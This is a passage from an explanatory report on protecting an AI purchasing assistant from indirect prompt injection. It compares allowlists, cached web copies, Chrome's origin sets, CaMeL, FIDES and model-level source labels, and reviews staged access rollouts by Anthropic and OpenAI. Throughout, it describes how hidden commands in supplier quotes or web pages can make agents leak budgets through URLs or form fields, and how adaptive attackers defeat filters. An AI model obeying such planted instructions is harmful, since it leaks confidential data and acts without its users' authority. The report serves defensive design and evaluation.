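Some purchasing tasks do need wide reading. *WideSearch* (2025) asked agents to compile complete tables of information on a topic, similar to the table a buyer might want of every harness supplier in a region, with prices and delivery times. When the model Kimi K2 made 128 attempts at each question, its best attempts scored close to 80 out of 100 on individual items, but it produced at least one completely correct table for fewer than 20% of the questions. Even if an assistant had a 95% chance of getting each fact right, independently of the others, a table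 of 20 suppliers with three facts each would be free of errors only about 5% of the time.

### Which tasks need the live web

The open web gives an agent both current information and information from sources that nobody could list in advance, so these two needs are easy to confuse. A task can have either or both. Checking today's price from a known supplier requires current information, but only from one predictable website. A search for unfamiliar suppliers has to cover many websites, but a month-old copy of them would usually be enough.

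| Purchasing task | Needs current information | Needs unlisted sources | Narrowest access that would usually work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a safety standard for gloves | No | No | A stored copy of the standard |
| Check a supplier's registration or credit record | Yes | No | A licensed database |
| Check a known supplier's price or stock | Yes | No | The supplier's website |
| Check whether a harness has been recalled | Yes | No | The regulator's and manufacturer's websites |
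| Find suppliers the company has never used | Rarely | Yes | A stored copy of many websites, or a broad trade directory |
| Find any firm that can deliver 200 harnesses by Friday | Yes | Yes | The live open web |

Only the last task clearly needs the live open web. This judgment is based on what each task requires, and a real company might find exceptions. For example, if a supplier doesn't publish its prices, the assistant would have to email for a quote.

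The benchmark results offer some support for separating the two needs. The answers to most BrowseComp and AA-Omniscience questions should stay the same for years, since otherwise the answer key would soon be wrong. The large gains on these sets are therefore mainly evidence that reading widely helps, and a large enough stored copy of the web could in principle provide most of them. A stored copy would still contain any hostile text from the original pages, but the assistant could read the copy without sending a request to the people who wrote those pages.

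### Gains measured without an attacker

Benchmark designers block leaked answers but do not usually plant false pages to mislead the agent, so the benchmark gains from web access are best read as upper estimates for an agent that someone is trying to deceive. Defences can also reduce an agent's usefulness.

Search raised the model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience from 38% to 74%. To cancel that gain, attackers would have to turn about 49% of the correct answers into wrong ones. Judged by accuracy alone, search could remain worthwhile even if attacks were common.

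Accuracy alone is a poor basis for the decision, though. An attacker would concentrate on the questions that determine who gets a large order, perhaps using agenda seeding. A thousand better answers about gloves also wouldn't make up for one leaked budget if the company lost a major negotiation because of the leak.

### What the purchasing assistant loses

The cost of restricting the assistant depends on which restriction the company chooses:

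- With a stored copy of the web, the assistant can still discover suppliers and compare reviews. It loses current prices, stock levels and recall notices, along with any supplier too new to be in the copy.
- With a licensed supplier database, it can search for new firms and check their records. It loses firms that the database omits and most first-hand reviews.
- With a fixed list of websites, it keeps current prices from listed suppliers and notices from regulators. It cannot discover a supplier or read an independent review anywhere else.
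- With only internal files and the supplier mailbox, it can compare quotes from firms that write to the company. It has no outside source for checking their claims.
- With only files written by staff, it also loses the quotes. It can choose among approved suppliers using past prices, which may be out of date.

A company could cover most of the tasks in the table by combining a trade directory to find suppliers, a short list of websites to check prices and recalls, and a mailbox for quotes. The assistant would then struggle mainly with urgent orders that no known supplier can fill and with small firms that aren't in any directory. A buyer could search for those suppliers in an ordinary browser if such cases come up only a few times a year, but if they make up most of the assistant's work, the company would have much less reason to use it.

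## Controls based on where content comes from

Provenance controls limit an agent according to where content came from, without needing to determine whether any particular text is hostile. Some restrict which pages the agent can fetch, as when a company gives its purchasing assistant a fixed list of websites. Others track content through the agent and restrict what that content can influence.

### Allowlists

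When an agent requests a page, software checks the domain name against an allowlist and refuses the request if the name isn't there. This excludes anyone who can publish only on their own website. Site operators placed most of the injections in the Common Crawl sample on their own sites, so a carefully chosen list would have kept those injections away from an agent.

The rest came from people writing on sites that someone else runs. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) points out that an allowlist leaves this route open, because every wiki page, comment field and third-party widget on an approved domain can carry an injection once an attacker can write to it. A third-party widget is a component, such as a review panel, that another company supplies, so its text can change without the site's owner editing anything.

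An agent with an allowlist is also hard to test, because most benchmarks put their hostile text on mock pages that the agent is not allowed to open. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues built a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the web, to solve this problem:

1. The agent requests a page from an approved site, and the proxy forwards the request unchanged.
2. The site returns the real page, and the proxy inserts one of 820 attack texts from six earlier benchmarks.
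3. The agent reads the altered page.
4. If the agent obeys an instruction to send data to a test server, the server records it.

The tester can hide the instructions in the page's code or with styling, or work them into an ordinary paragraph. The paper presents the tool but gives no attack success rates. A clean result may not mean that the agent ignored the instructions. If the company's allowlist blocks the test server, the server will record nothing even when the agent tried to obey.

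An allowlist stops the assistant from sending data straight to an attacker's server, but the assistant can still post data on an approved site where the attacker can read it, as Comet did on Reddit. An approved domain can also get a new owner, as happened in ForcedLeak.

Researchers do not seem to have measured how many tasks an agent fails because of an allowlist. That number depends on how often its tasks require a site that is not on the list.

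### Stored copies of web pages

An agent that fetches a live page can leak private data in the address it requests. An agent that uses stored copies instead retrieves text that an index collected earlier, and the page's owner receives nothing. A hostile page could still tell the agent to open an address containing private data, but the index would have no page at that address. Stored copies would also defeat Ayush Paul's alphabet trick, because his site would not receive the agent's link choices.

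This protection fails if the index fetches missing pages on demand, because the request would then reach the attacker. The operator of the index also sees every query, so a company with sensitive projects would have to trust that operator or run its own index.

Google uses a related but weaker control in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that a fixed check allows a web address written by the model only if the address is known and public. An address containing the budget should fail this check. However, Chrome still loads the live page, so the page's owner can see the visit.

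Stored copies of web pages preserve any hostile text in them. Common Crawl, a collection of such copies, contained the injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted. Using older copies would not help much, because most of the affected pages had contained an injection for months.

The company can scan a stored copy before any agent reads it, and an attacker cannot then alter the text or show the agent a different version. However, the text may be out of date.

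### Chrome's separation of reading and acting

Parker also describes a design called Agent Origin Sets, which limits where Chrome's agent can act as well as what it can read. For each task, a component called a gating function decides which origins are relevant. It never receives the content of web pages, so a hostile page cannot influence it directly. It sorts origins into two sets:

- Read-only origins are sites whose content the agent may read.
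- Read-writable origins are sites where the agent may also click and type.

When Chrome passes a page to the model, it leaves out any frame from an origin in neither set. This would exclude most advertisements.

Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to compare harness prices on two suppliers' websites and add the cheaper harness to a basket in the company's ordering portal. The suppliers' sites would be read-only and the portal read-writable, so a hidden command on a supplier's page could not make the assistant type the budget into a form there. But if the buyer asked the assistant to request quotes through the suppliers' web forms, those sites would have to be writable, and a hidden command could again make the assistant send the budget to a supplier.

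Controls based on origin also can't distinguish between authors on the same page. A Reddit post and a hostile comment below it share an origin, so these controls either let the agent read both or block both.

In Chrome, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic compares each action the agent proposes with the user's goal and can veto the action. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the page that prompted it. Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent visits a banking site, and the agent is supposed to pause before it makes a payment or sends a message.

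Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it limited where the agent could act but not what it could read. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, testing Chrome about two months after Parker's post, found that Gemini could read a frame from another site. Parker doesn't say how many attacks the system stopped or how many tasks it caused to fail, but says Google will adjust it to reduce unnecessary friction.

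### CaMeL's planner and reader

CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind, works at a finer scale than a website. It tracks individual values inside the agent, such as a price or an email address. It divides the work between two language models:

- The planner reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It never sees the text that those tools return. It writes a short program for the whole task.
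- The reader extracts information from untrusted text, such as the price in a quote. It cannot call any tools.

Ordinary software runs the program, records where every value came from, and checks each tool call against a security policy.

Suppose the buyer asks the purchasing assistant to find the best price in three suppliers' quotes, check it against the budget and email the result to a named manager. The request would go through CaMeL roughly as follows:

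1. The planner writes a program that opens the quotes, extracts the prices, picks the lowest one within budget and emails the manager. It has not seen any of the quotes.
2. The software opens the quotes and labels their contents as coming from the suppliers.
3. The reader extracts the prices. One quote contains a hidden command to email the budget to the supplier. The reader cannot send email, and the program has no step that would do so.
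4. The software picks the lowest price and records that the result depends on both the quotes and the budget.
5. Before the email goes out, the policy checks that the manager may see this information. The address came from the buyer's request, so no supplier could have changed it.

The supplier could still cheat if the hidden text made the reader report a false price. The program would then run as planned but send the manager a bad recommendation.

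CaMeL is awkward for open-web research because its planner has to write its program before any tool returns results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that developers must first describe the format of the data each tool returns. This is a modest, one-time job for an order database, but suppliers' websites have no common format. A research agent also usually chooses its next search based on what it has just read, which CaMeL's planner cannot do because it never receives the pages.

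### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Researchers usually test designs like CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. Testers can run each of its 97 user tasks with or without an injection hidden in the data.

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested several defences, including their own design of the same name, on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. In Progent, one of the other defences, the agent's model writes a policy listing which tool calls to allow. In DRIFT, another defence, the model writes a plan, and a checker compares later tool calls with that plan.

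| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.5% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 17,100 |

Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, 17 of them on the same model. But CaMeL also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack by more than half. One major reason is that small models often write programs that do not run, as Granite-4.2-8B did in 68% of runs.

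Gemma-4-12B produced a working program about 97% of the time. With that model, CaMeL cut successful attacks from 357 to zero, while the share of tasks completed under attack fell only from 63.4% to 55.5%. A company with a more capable model might therefore lose far fewer tasks than the averages suggest.

Even with better programs, though, CaMeL may still reduce the number of tasks that agents complete. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

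CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that tasks took an average of 165 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B, at least ten times as long as without a defence. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which used GPT-4o, the median task needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens. A buyer might accept a three-minute wait for a comparison of suppliers, but probably not for a question about last month's orders.

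CapLite uses fewer resources because the model lists the actions it intends to take instead of writing a program. It makes this list before it reads any data. Ordinary software then allows an action only if its recipient, amount and destination appear in the user's request. If the buyer asks the assistant to order from whichever supplier is cheapest, the request doesn't name the supplier, so the assistant has to ask for confirmation. Xu and colleagues counted every such question as a failed task, but they caused only 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures. Most failures came from poor planning by small models.

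### Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label shows whether the data came from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and only people allowed to read both may read it. For example:

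- The buyer and the finance director may read the budget.
- The buyer and the supplier may read the supplier's quote.
- Only the buyer may read a message that combines the two.

FIDES can therefore block an email to the supplier that contains both, without having to recognise an attack. A second policy blocks important actions, such as payments, if untrusted text has influenced the choice of action.

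Unlike CaMeL's planner, the model in FIDES can choose its next step after each result. To keep untrusted text out of the model's context, the software stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or ask an isolated model a question about it. In the full design, the software can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no. A supplier's email could then influence whether the assistant treats a delivery as late, but the answer could not contain a command from the email.

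Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES let through 21 when it only hid the untrusted text, and none when it also enforced its policies. The cost in completed tasks, measured without attacks, varied widely:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
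| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered some of the tasks that the policies alone would have blocked, except in travel. Many of the remaining failures were by design. Banking tasks often required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid when the file is untrusted. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mishandled the variables, and OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, did better.

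The result of zero successful attacks depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, so they knew where the attacks would be. A company would have to decide for itself which fields an outsider can write to, and one wrong label could let an attack through.

FIDES also allows a small leak, because it controls the data an agent sends but not what someone could infer from the agent's choices. If the purchasing assistant asks for express delivery only when the budget allows it, a supplier learns something about the budget.

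### Labels inside the model

CaMeL and FIDES leave the language model unchanged and restrict the system around it. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) instead changes the model so that it processes text differently depending on its source. The application gives every token one of four labels: developer, model, user or trusted data, and untrusted source.

The labels take effect through attention, the calculation that determines how much the model draws on one token while processing another. Zhang, Huang and Gu add a term to the usual attention score:

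score = (usual score) + B(source of the current token, source of the other token)

The model learns the values of B during training. B starts at zero for most pairs of sources, but at a large negative number when the model's own tokens or the user's tokens draw on untrusted ones, so untrusted text has much less influence on the answer. An attacker who imitates the user's style can defeat the ordinary tags that Ye and colleagues tested, but cannot change a label this way.

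Zhang, Huang and Gu report attack success rates near zero on four sets of injections, compared with 17% to 33% for the unprotected Llama 3 8B. An existing detector, DataSentinel, missed at most 2.3% of the injections in each set, so the improvement over the best filters is small on these fixed attacks. They also report that the protected model withstood attackers with full access to its internals.

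In the model's training examples, only the injected command had the untrusted label, while the rest of the document counted as trusted. A real application cannot identify which sentence is the attack, so it would have to label a supplier's whole page as untrusted, and the model might then ignore the prices as well as the command. The main test of usefulness compared answers to general questions, so it does not show whether the model could still use such a page. All the models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

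### Adaptive attacks on filters and trained models

Filters and model training do not depend on provenance, but companies often use them instead of stricter controls because they interfere less with an agent's work. They also look better in fixed tests than against an attacker who adapts. Ma and colleagues measured the difference with an automated attacker that knew only whether each attempt had succeeded:

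1. It ranked a set of existing injections by how many tasks each one hijacked.
2. A language model studied the ranking, guessed what kind of defence was in place and wrote a new injection.
3. The attacker tested the new injection and added it to the ranking.

It stopped after six rounds. These are the results for agents using GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
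| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT (plan checker) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed by between a quarter and a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. CaMeL and ROPE, which track where data came from, remained effective because rewording an injection does not change its source. ROPE lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points, but some of its developers also worked on AutoDojo, so an independent test would be useful.

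The wording of the user's request mattered too. Adaptive attacks beat PIGuard in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user let the content determine the action. "Order 200 harnesses from our usual supplier at £40 each" is therefore much safer than "Deal with today's supplier emails", because with the second request, an attacker's instructions look like the work the assistant is supposed to do.

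Training a model to resist injections has a similar weakness. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model trained on known attacks may not resist new ones, even in the same scenario. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested recent models against an automated attacker built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most resistant target, but 13% of attacks on it succeeded when the attacker could query it up to 150 times, and 34% succeeded at the highest query limit. A supplier could practise on its own copy of a widely available agent instead of sending all those attempts to the company.

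### Misled conclusions

The strong results for CaMeL, CapLite and FIDES apply to attacks that hijack an agent's actions. One of AgentDojo's attacks only tries to get a particular sentence into the agent's final answer. Xu and colleagues left it out of their attack success rates and acknowledge that CapLite does not defend against it. Costa and colleagues also did not count attacks that changed only the text of a result. They note that an email could trick the isolated model into writing an empty summary.

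FIDES could block this by requiring the content of a message to be trusted as well as its recipient. But the purchasing assistant could then never email anyone a summary of suppliers' quotes.

Tracking provenance shows what influenced a conclusion, not whether the conclusion is right. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, makes the distinction that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. The record can still help the buyer, who might reject a recommendation after seeing that it rests entirely on the supplier's brochure. Automating that judgement is harder, and the provenance tagging that Luo and colleagues tried had little effect on agenda seeding.

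Allowlists protect better against misled conclusions because they block content before the agent reads it. The agenda-seeding attack needed three pages on three domains, and a newly registered domain would not be on the list. However, an allowlist does not help when an approved supplier lies on its own website.

### What an internal-data agent still needs

Removing web access makes some of these controls unnecessary, but not the ones that limit what the agent can do with the text it reads.

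| Control | Staff-only assistant | Mixed-source assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of sites to read | Not needed | Not needed, unless the software previews links |
| Stored copies of web pages | Not needed | Not needed, unless the software previews links |
| Limits on where data can go | Needed if the assistant can send messages or display links and images | Needed |
| Tracking of untrusted data | Useful for text that staff copy from outside | Needed |
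| Confirmation of important actions | Needed, because staff and models make mistakes | Needed |
| Injection filter | Useful for text that staff copy from outside | Useful, but not enough alone |

Google's own practice supports keeping such limits. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes the protections for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office software, including user confirmation, checks on web addresses, and rules about which tools the assistant may use in sequence. When Google learns of a new attack, it can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model. Gavish gives no success rates.

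For a mixed-source assistant, the labels have to reflect who wrote the text, so the supplier mailbox should count as untrusted. Text that employees paste in from outside is harder to label because the software will probably record the employee as the author. Both CaMeL and FIDES would then treat a supplier's words as trusted. The company could prevent this by having staff upload outside documents through a tool that records the original source.

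## How access is widened in stages

A company can give an agent little access at first and widen it as tests and experience allow. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released web-connected agents in roughly this way, and they have published much of what access they granted, when, and on what evidence.

### Anthropic's browser extension

Anthropic first offered its Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* explains that the agent could click and fill in forms on most websites, but not on financial, adult or pirated-content sites. By default, it asked the user before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic also looked for testers whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

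At that point, attacks on the extension succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them, across 123 test cases in which the agent worked without asking for approval. Willison called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic said it wanted the rates much closer to zero before a wider release and hoped the pilot would reveal attacks its own tests had missed. A small pilot limits the number of people an attack can harm, but it doesn't reduce how severe the harm to each person can be.

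By late August 2026, Anthropic had opened the extension to every paid plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the agent could now act without the user approving every step. A classifier compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. Anthropic announced both changes together, so it would have been hard to tell whether any later rise in incidents came from the larger number of users or the agent's greater independence.

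Anthropic justified the release with new test results. No attack in its original test succeeded against any of three recent models, even without the extra safeguards, so Anthropic replaced that test with a harder one. In the harder test, with all safeguards running, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

The harder test also casts doubt on the earlier results. Attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards, and the best safeguards of November 2025 lowered the rate only to 16.7%. A company that had widened access because of the 1.4% rate Anthropic reported for the same model in 2025 would have relied on protection that did little against stronger attacks.

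Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention LayerX's puzzle attack, and the published results don't show whether the new safeguards stop it.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives the settings as of late October 2026. The extension still blocks adult and pirated-content sites, but the agent can now open financial sites with the user's permission. Automatic approval is the default in the extension's newer side panel.

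The settings are stricter for organisations that have enabled Anthropic's options for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. The extension is off by default for them, and after an administrator turns it on, the agent can open only the sites the administrator has allowed. Anthropic doesn't report taking back any access it had given to ordinary users.

### OpenAI's coding agent

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, started with much less access. As OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) explains, each task ran in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. The container had internet access while it downloaded the user's code and any software packages the code needed, but lost it before the model took control.

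Hostile text could still reach the model in the code or the packages, but the model could not send data to an outside server. In OpenAI's own test, the model ignored 98% of injections. Without an outside connection, the other 2% could do only limited harm.

On June 3, 2025, eighteen days after launching Codex, OpenAI let users give it internet access during tasks, according to an update to *Introducing Codex* (2025). OpenAI left the decision to users and gave them ways to limit the access. The update cites no test showing that the model had become safe enough to go online.

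OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes those limits for the version that runs on OpenAI's servers. Internet access is off by default, and a user who turns it on can choose from three settings:

- An empty allowlist, to which the user adds each site.
- A preset allowlist of about 70 domains that programmers often need, to which the user can add more.
- The whole web.

Users can also restrict Codex to three types of web request, GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally retrieve information instead of submitting it. Willison thought OpenAI's approach looked sensible. GitHub takes a middle position with its coding agent, whose firewall has a recommended allowlist switched on by default.

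The preset list includes popular platforms where strangers can publish, such as GitHub and several package libraries, so content from an approved site may still come from an untrusted author. A GET request can also carry private data in its URL, although the attacker would need some way to read that URL at an approved site.

Codex can also run on a user's own computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in June 2026, explains that commands Codex runs there have no network access by default. Its search tool is on, but it uses OpenAI's stored index of web pages unless the user switches to live search. If the user gives Codex full access to the computer, however, search defaults to live pages. In November 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) still described the network limits as user-controlled.

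OpenAI may have briefly withdrawn internet access in the first month. In late June 2025, users reported in a forum thread, *Codex missing internet access controls*, that the setting had disappeared, and some said that projects with access had lost it. Users later reported that it had come back. Nobody in the thread gives an official explanation, so this may have been a fault rather than a safety decision.

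### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Unlike Codex, where users add access to a restricted agent, ChatGPT has a Lockdown Mode that lets people remove access. OpenAI launched it on February 13, 2026, for the versions of ChatGPT sold to large organisations, schools and healthcare providers, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI intended it for a small group, such as executives at prominent organisations, and said that most users did not need it. On June 4, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and smaller businesses.

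OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what the mode restricted in early December 2026:

- ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages.
- Deep research and agent mode are off.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis or retrieve images from the web, but users can still upload their own.
- Users cannot let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, connect to the network.

On personal and smaller business accounts, the mode also blocks live connections to outside services that conflict with its protections. In larger organisations, administrators decide which connected apps stay available. OpenAI advises them to enable only apps they trust and to avoid any action whose result an attacker might be able to see. For example, posting a comment on a portal that suppliers can read would be riskier than updating an order record that only staff can open.

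OpenAI defends the mode with the usual argument that browsing stored copies sends nothing to an attacker, but it does not cite attack success rates. It acknowledges that an injection could still make an answer wrong and that data could leave through apps an administrator has enabled. The mode has no effect on Codex, so an employee who turns it on in ChatGPT could still have a coding agent connected to the web.

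People on personal accounts can switch the mode off for a single chat. In a managed organisation, the mode overrides an employee's other permissions, and only a workspace owner can switch it off. The managed arrangement is safer for a purchasing department, because a buyer in a hurry cannot remove the protection when a task seems to need the live web.

OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features that use the network. It plans to remove each label once security has improved enough for general use, but it gives no threshold, so when a label is removed, customers cannot check whether the feature met the standard or OpenAI relaxed it.

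### Settings and advice

Much of what developers publish about limiting access is advice that their software doesn't enforce. Anthropic recommends that users of its browser extension start with trusted sites and avoid both unfamiliar sites and those with user-generated content from unknown sources. It also advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts or open work accounts that hold sensitive company data. But a user can still give the agent permission to open a bank's website. To enforce the advice across a company, an administrator has to turn it into an allowlist.

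In guidance for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends that an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. A company can use this principle to order the stages. Each time it lets its agent read text from a new group of people, it should either take away some of the agent's powers or keep the new text away from those powers. Both this principle and Meta's Rule of Two are recommendations that a company can ignore.

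### A sequence for the purchasing assistant

The sequence below is a proposal, not an established standard, based on these product records and the evidence on attacks and controls. The assistant starts with read-only access to staff-written files, and each step adds a source.

| Step | New writers | New outbound channels | Controls to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-written data | Authenticated staff | None, if answers cannot contain links or images | A record of who wrote each file, and the same file permissions as the buyer |
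| Inbound outside documents | Anyone who can email the company or upload a file | None, if a buyer sends all replies | Untrusted labels on outside text, and no link previews |
| Stored set of approved sites | Owners of those sites and anyone who can post on them | None to the sites, but the operator of the index sees the queries | A scan of each page before the assistant can read it |
| Live approved sites | The same people, who can now change the text at any time | Web requests to approved sites | No posting or form-filling, and regular checks on who owns each domain |
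| Open reading in a separate agent | Anyone who can publish on the web | Web requests to any site, containing only what the separate agent knows | No private files, logged-in accounts or shared memory |
| Open reading alongside private data | The same people, whose text now reaches the agent that can open the budget | Web requests to any site, with private data in reach | Tracking of private data, and human approval of anything that leaves the company |

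The steps are not in strict order of risk. Judging by the résumé figures, a supplier mailbox could easily contain more hostile text than a few carefully chosen websites. A company that rarely needs the assistant to read quotes could add the stored sites first.

The separate agent works alongside the main assistant. Suppose the buyer needs 200 harnesses by Friday and no known supplier has them. The buyer writes a question for the separate agent, which searches the web and returns suppliers' names, prices and delivery dates in a fixed form. If the main assistant wrote the question, it could include the budget, and the separation would fail. The main assistant should also treat the results as untrusted, because they could include a supplier's false price or hidden command.

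Each step needs tests of both usefulness and security. If the assistant already completes nearly all its tasks, the company has no reason to take the next step, however safe it seems. The security tests should use the same model, tools and settings as the deployed assistant.

| Step | Security test to pass | Trigger for reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-written data | The assistant never reveals a file that the buyer asking the question cannot open | It reveals a restricted file, or staff add outside text without a label |
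| Inbound outside documents | Testers who know the defences cannot make it take an unauthorised action by email | A real message causes an unauthorised action |
| Stored set of approved sites | Planted pages, including some with an invented certificate, change its recommendation no more often than the company has agreed to accept | A buyer finds that a false page decided a recommendation |
| Live approved sites | Fake budget figures never appear in its web requests | A fake figure appears in a request, or an approved domain changes owner |
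| Open reading in a separate agent | The agent cannot obtain private data even when a tester asks it to | Private data appears in its questions, notes or requests |
| Open reading alongside private data | Testers who adapt their attacks cannot extract data or cause an unauthorised action | Any leak, or a published attack that works on the same product |

A company also has to decide how many attacks to try. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the true success rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

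3 ÷ n

If 300 test attacks all failed, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 1%. The attacks must differ from one another, because 300 versions of the same email are closer to one test than to 300. At a 1% success rate, a company that received 20 hostile emails a year would suffer one successful attack every five years on average. That might be acceptable if the attack could only spoil a recommendation, but not if it could send out the company's budget before a negotiation.

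Some triggers depend on the company noticing an attack, but an attack like EchoLeak leaves employees little to notice. Fake budget figures help detect leaks because software can search the assistant's outgoing traffic for them, and no legitimate request should contain them. The search would miss a leak in which the assistant encoded the figures or revealed them through the links it chose.

The assistant should also go back a step when it gets a new model or a new tool, even if there has been no incident, and stay there until it passes the test again, because the old result was for a different system. The same should happen when a stronger test becomes available, as one did for Anthropic's extension.

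Returning to an earlier stage of access also means deleting what the assistant saved. If the company disconnects the assistant from the web but keeps the notes the assistant made there, some people who write web pages can still influence it through those notes.

Most companies should probably stop at the separate agent, which can already search the whole web. The last step mainly saves the buyer from writing the question and passing the results along, but it also gives one agent all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Human approval becomes harder too, since a research agent may request hundreds of pages and nobody will check every address carefully. The step makes sense only if the company could tolerate a leak of everything the agent can read.

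### Whether access is ever narrowed again

A critic could say that stages like these only ever widen access, so a cautious start becomes a slow way of approving full access. The product records partly support this. Anthropic went from 1,000 users to every paid plan, from blocking financial sites to asking permission, and from user approval to automatic approval. OpenAI offered Codex users internet access less than three weeks after launching the product without it.

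People also come to rely on access once they have it. When the Codex setting disappeared, one user complained that many of their workflows had stopped working, and others called the product nearly useless without it. A purchasing department would probably react the same way to a restriction, because its buyers would notice every task the assistant could no longer do but not any attacks the restriction had prevented.

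Access can still narrow after an incident. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on stored web material, and will do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Defaults can also stay restrictive after users gain new options. Codex's internet connection was still off by default a year after OpenAI first let users turn it on.

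When a company widens an assistant's access, reversal should be the default. The company could give each step an end date, for example six months away, after which the assistant returns to the previous step unless someone reruns the test and renews the access. The manager whose team saves time by using the assistant should not decide whether to renew it. The company should also practise returning to the previous step for a day, because a department that has forgotten how to work without web access will resist giving it up.

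No published study seems to compare staged access with immediate access. The product records cannot isolate the effect of staging, because the developers changed their models and safeguards while they were widening access. Anthropic's first testers were also unusual, since it had asked for people without sensitive set-ups. A successful pilot with such testers could be weak evidence that access is safe for a purchasing department with a confidential budget.

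A large company could run the comparison itself, in a test environment with invented budgets. Half of its purchasing teams would widen their agents' access in stages, while the other half would give their agents open web access on the first day. Real attacks would probably be too rare to show a difference, so testers would have to plant hostile emails and pages for both groups. The company could then compare how much data leaked, how many recommendations were wrong and how many purchases each group completed.
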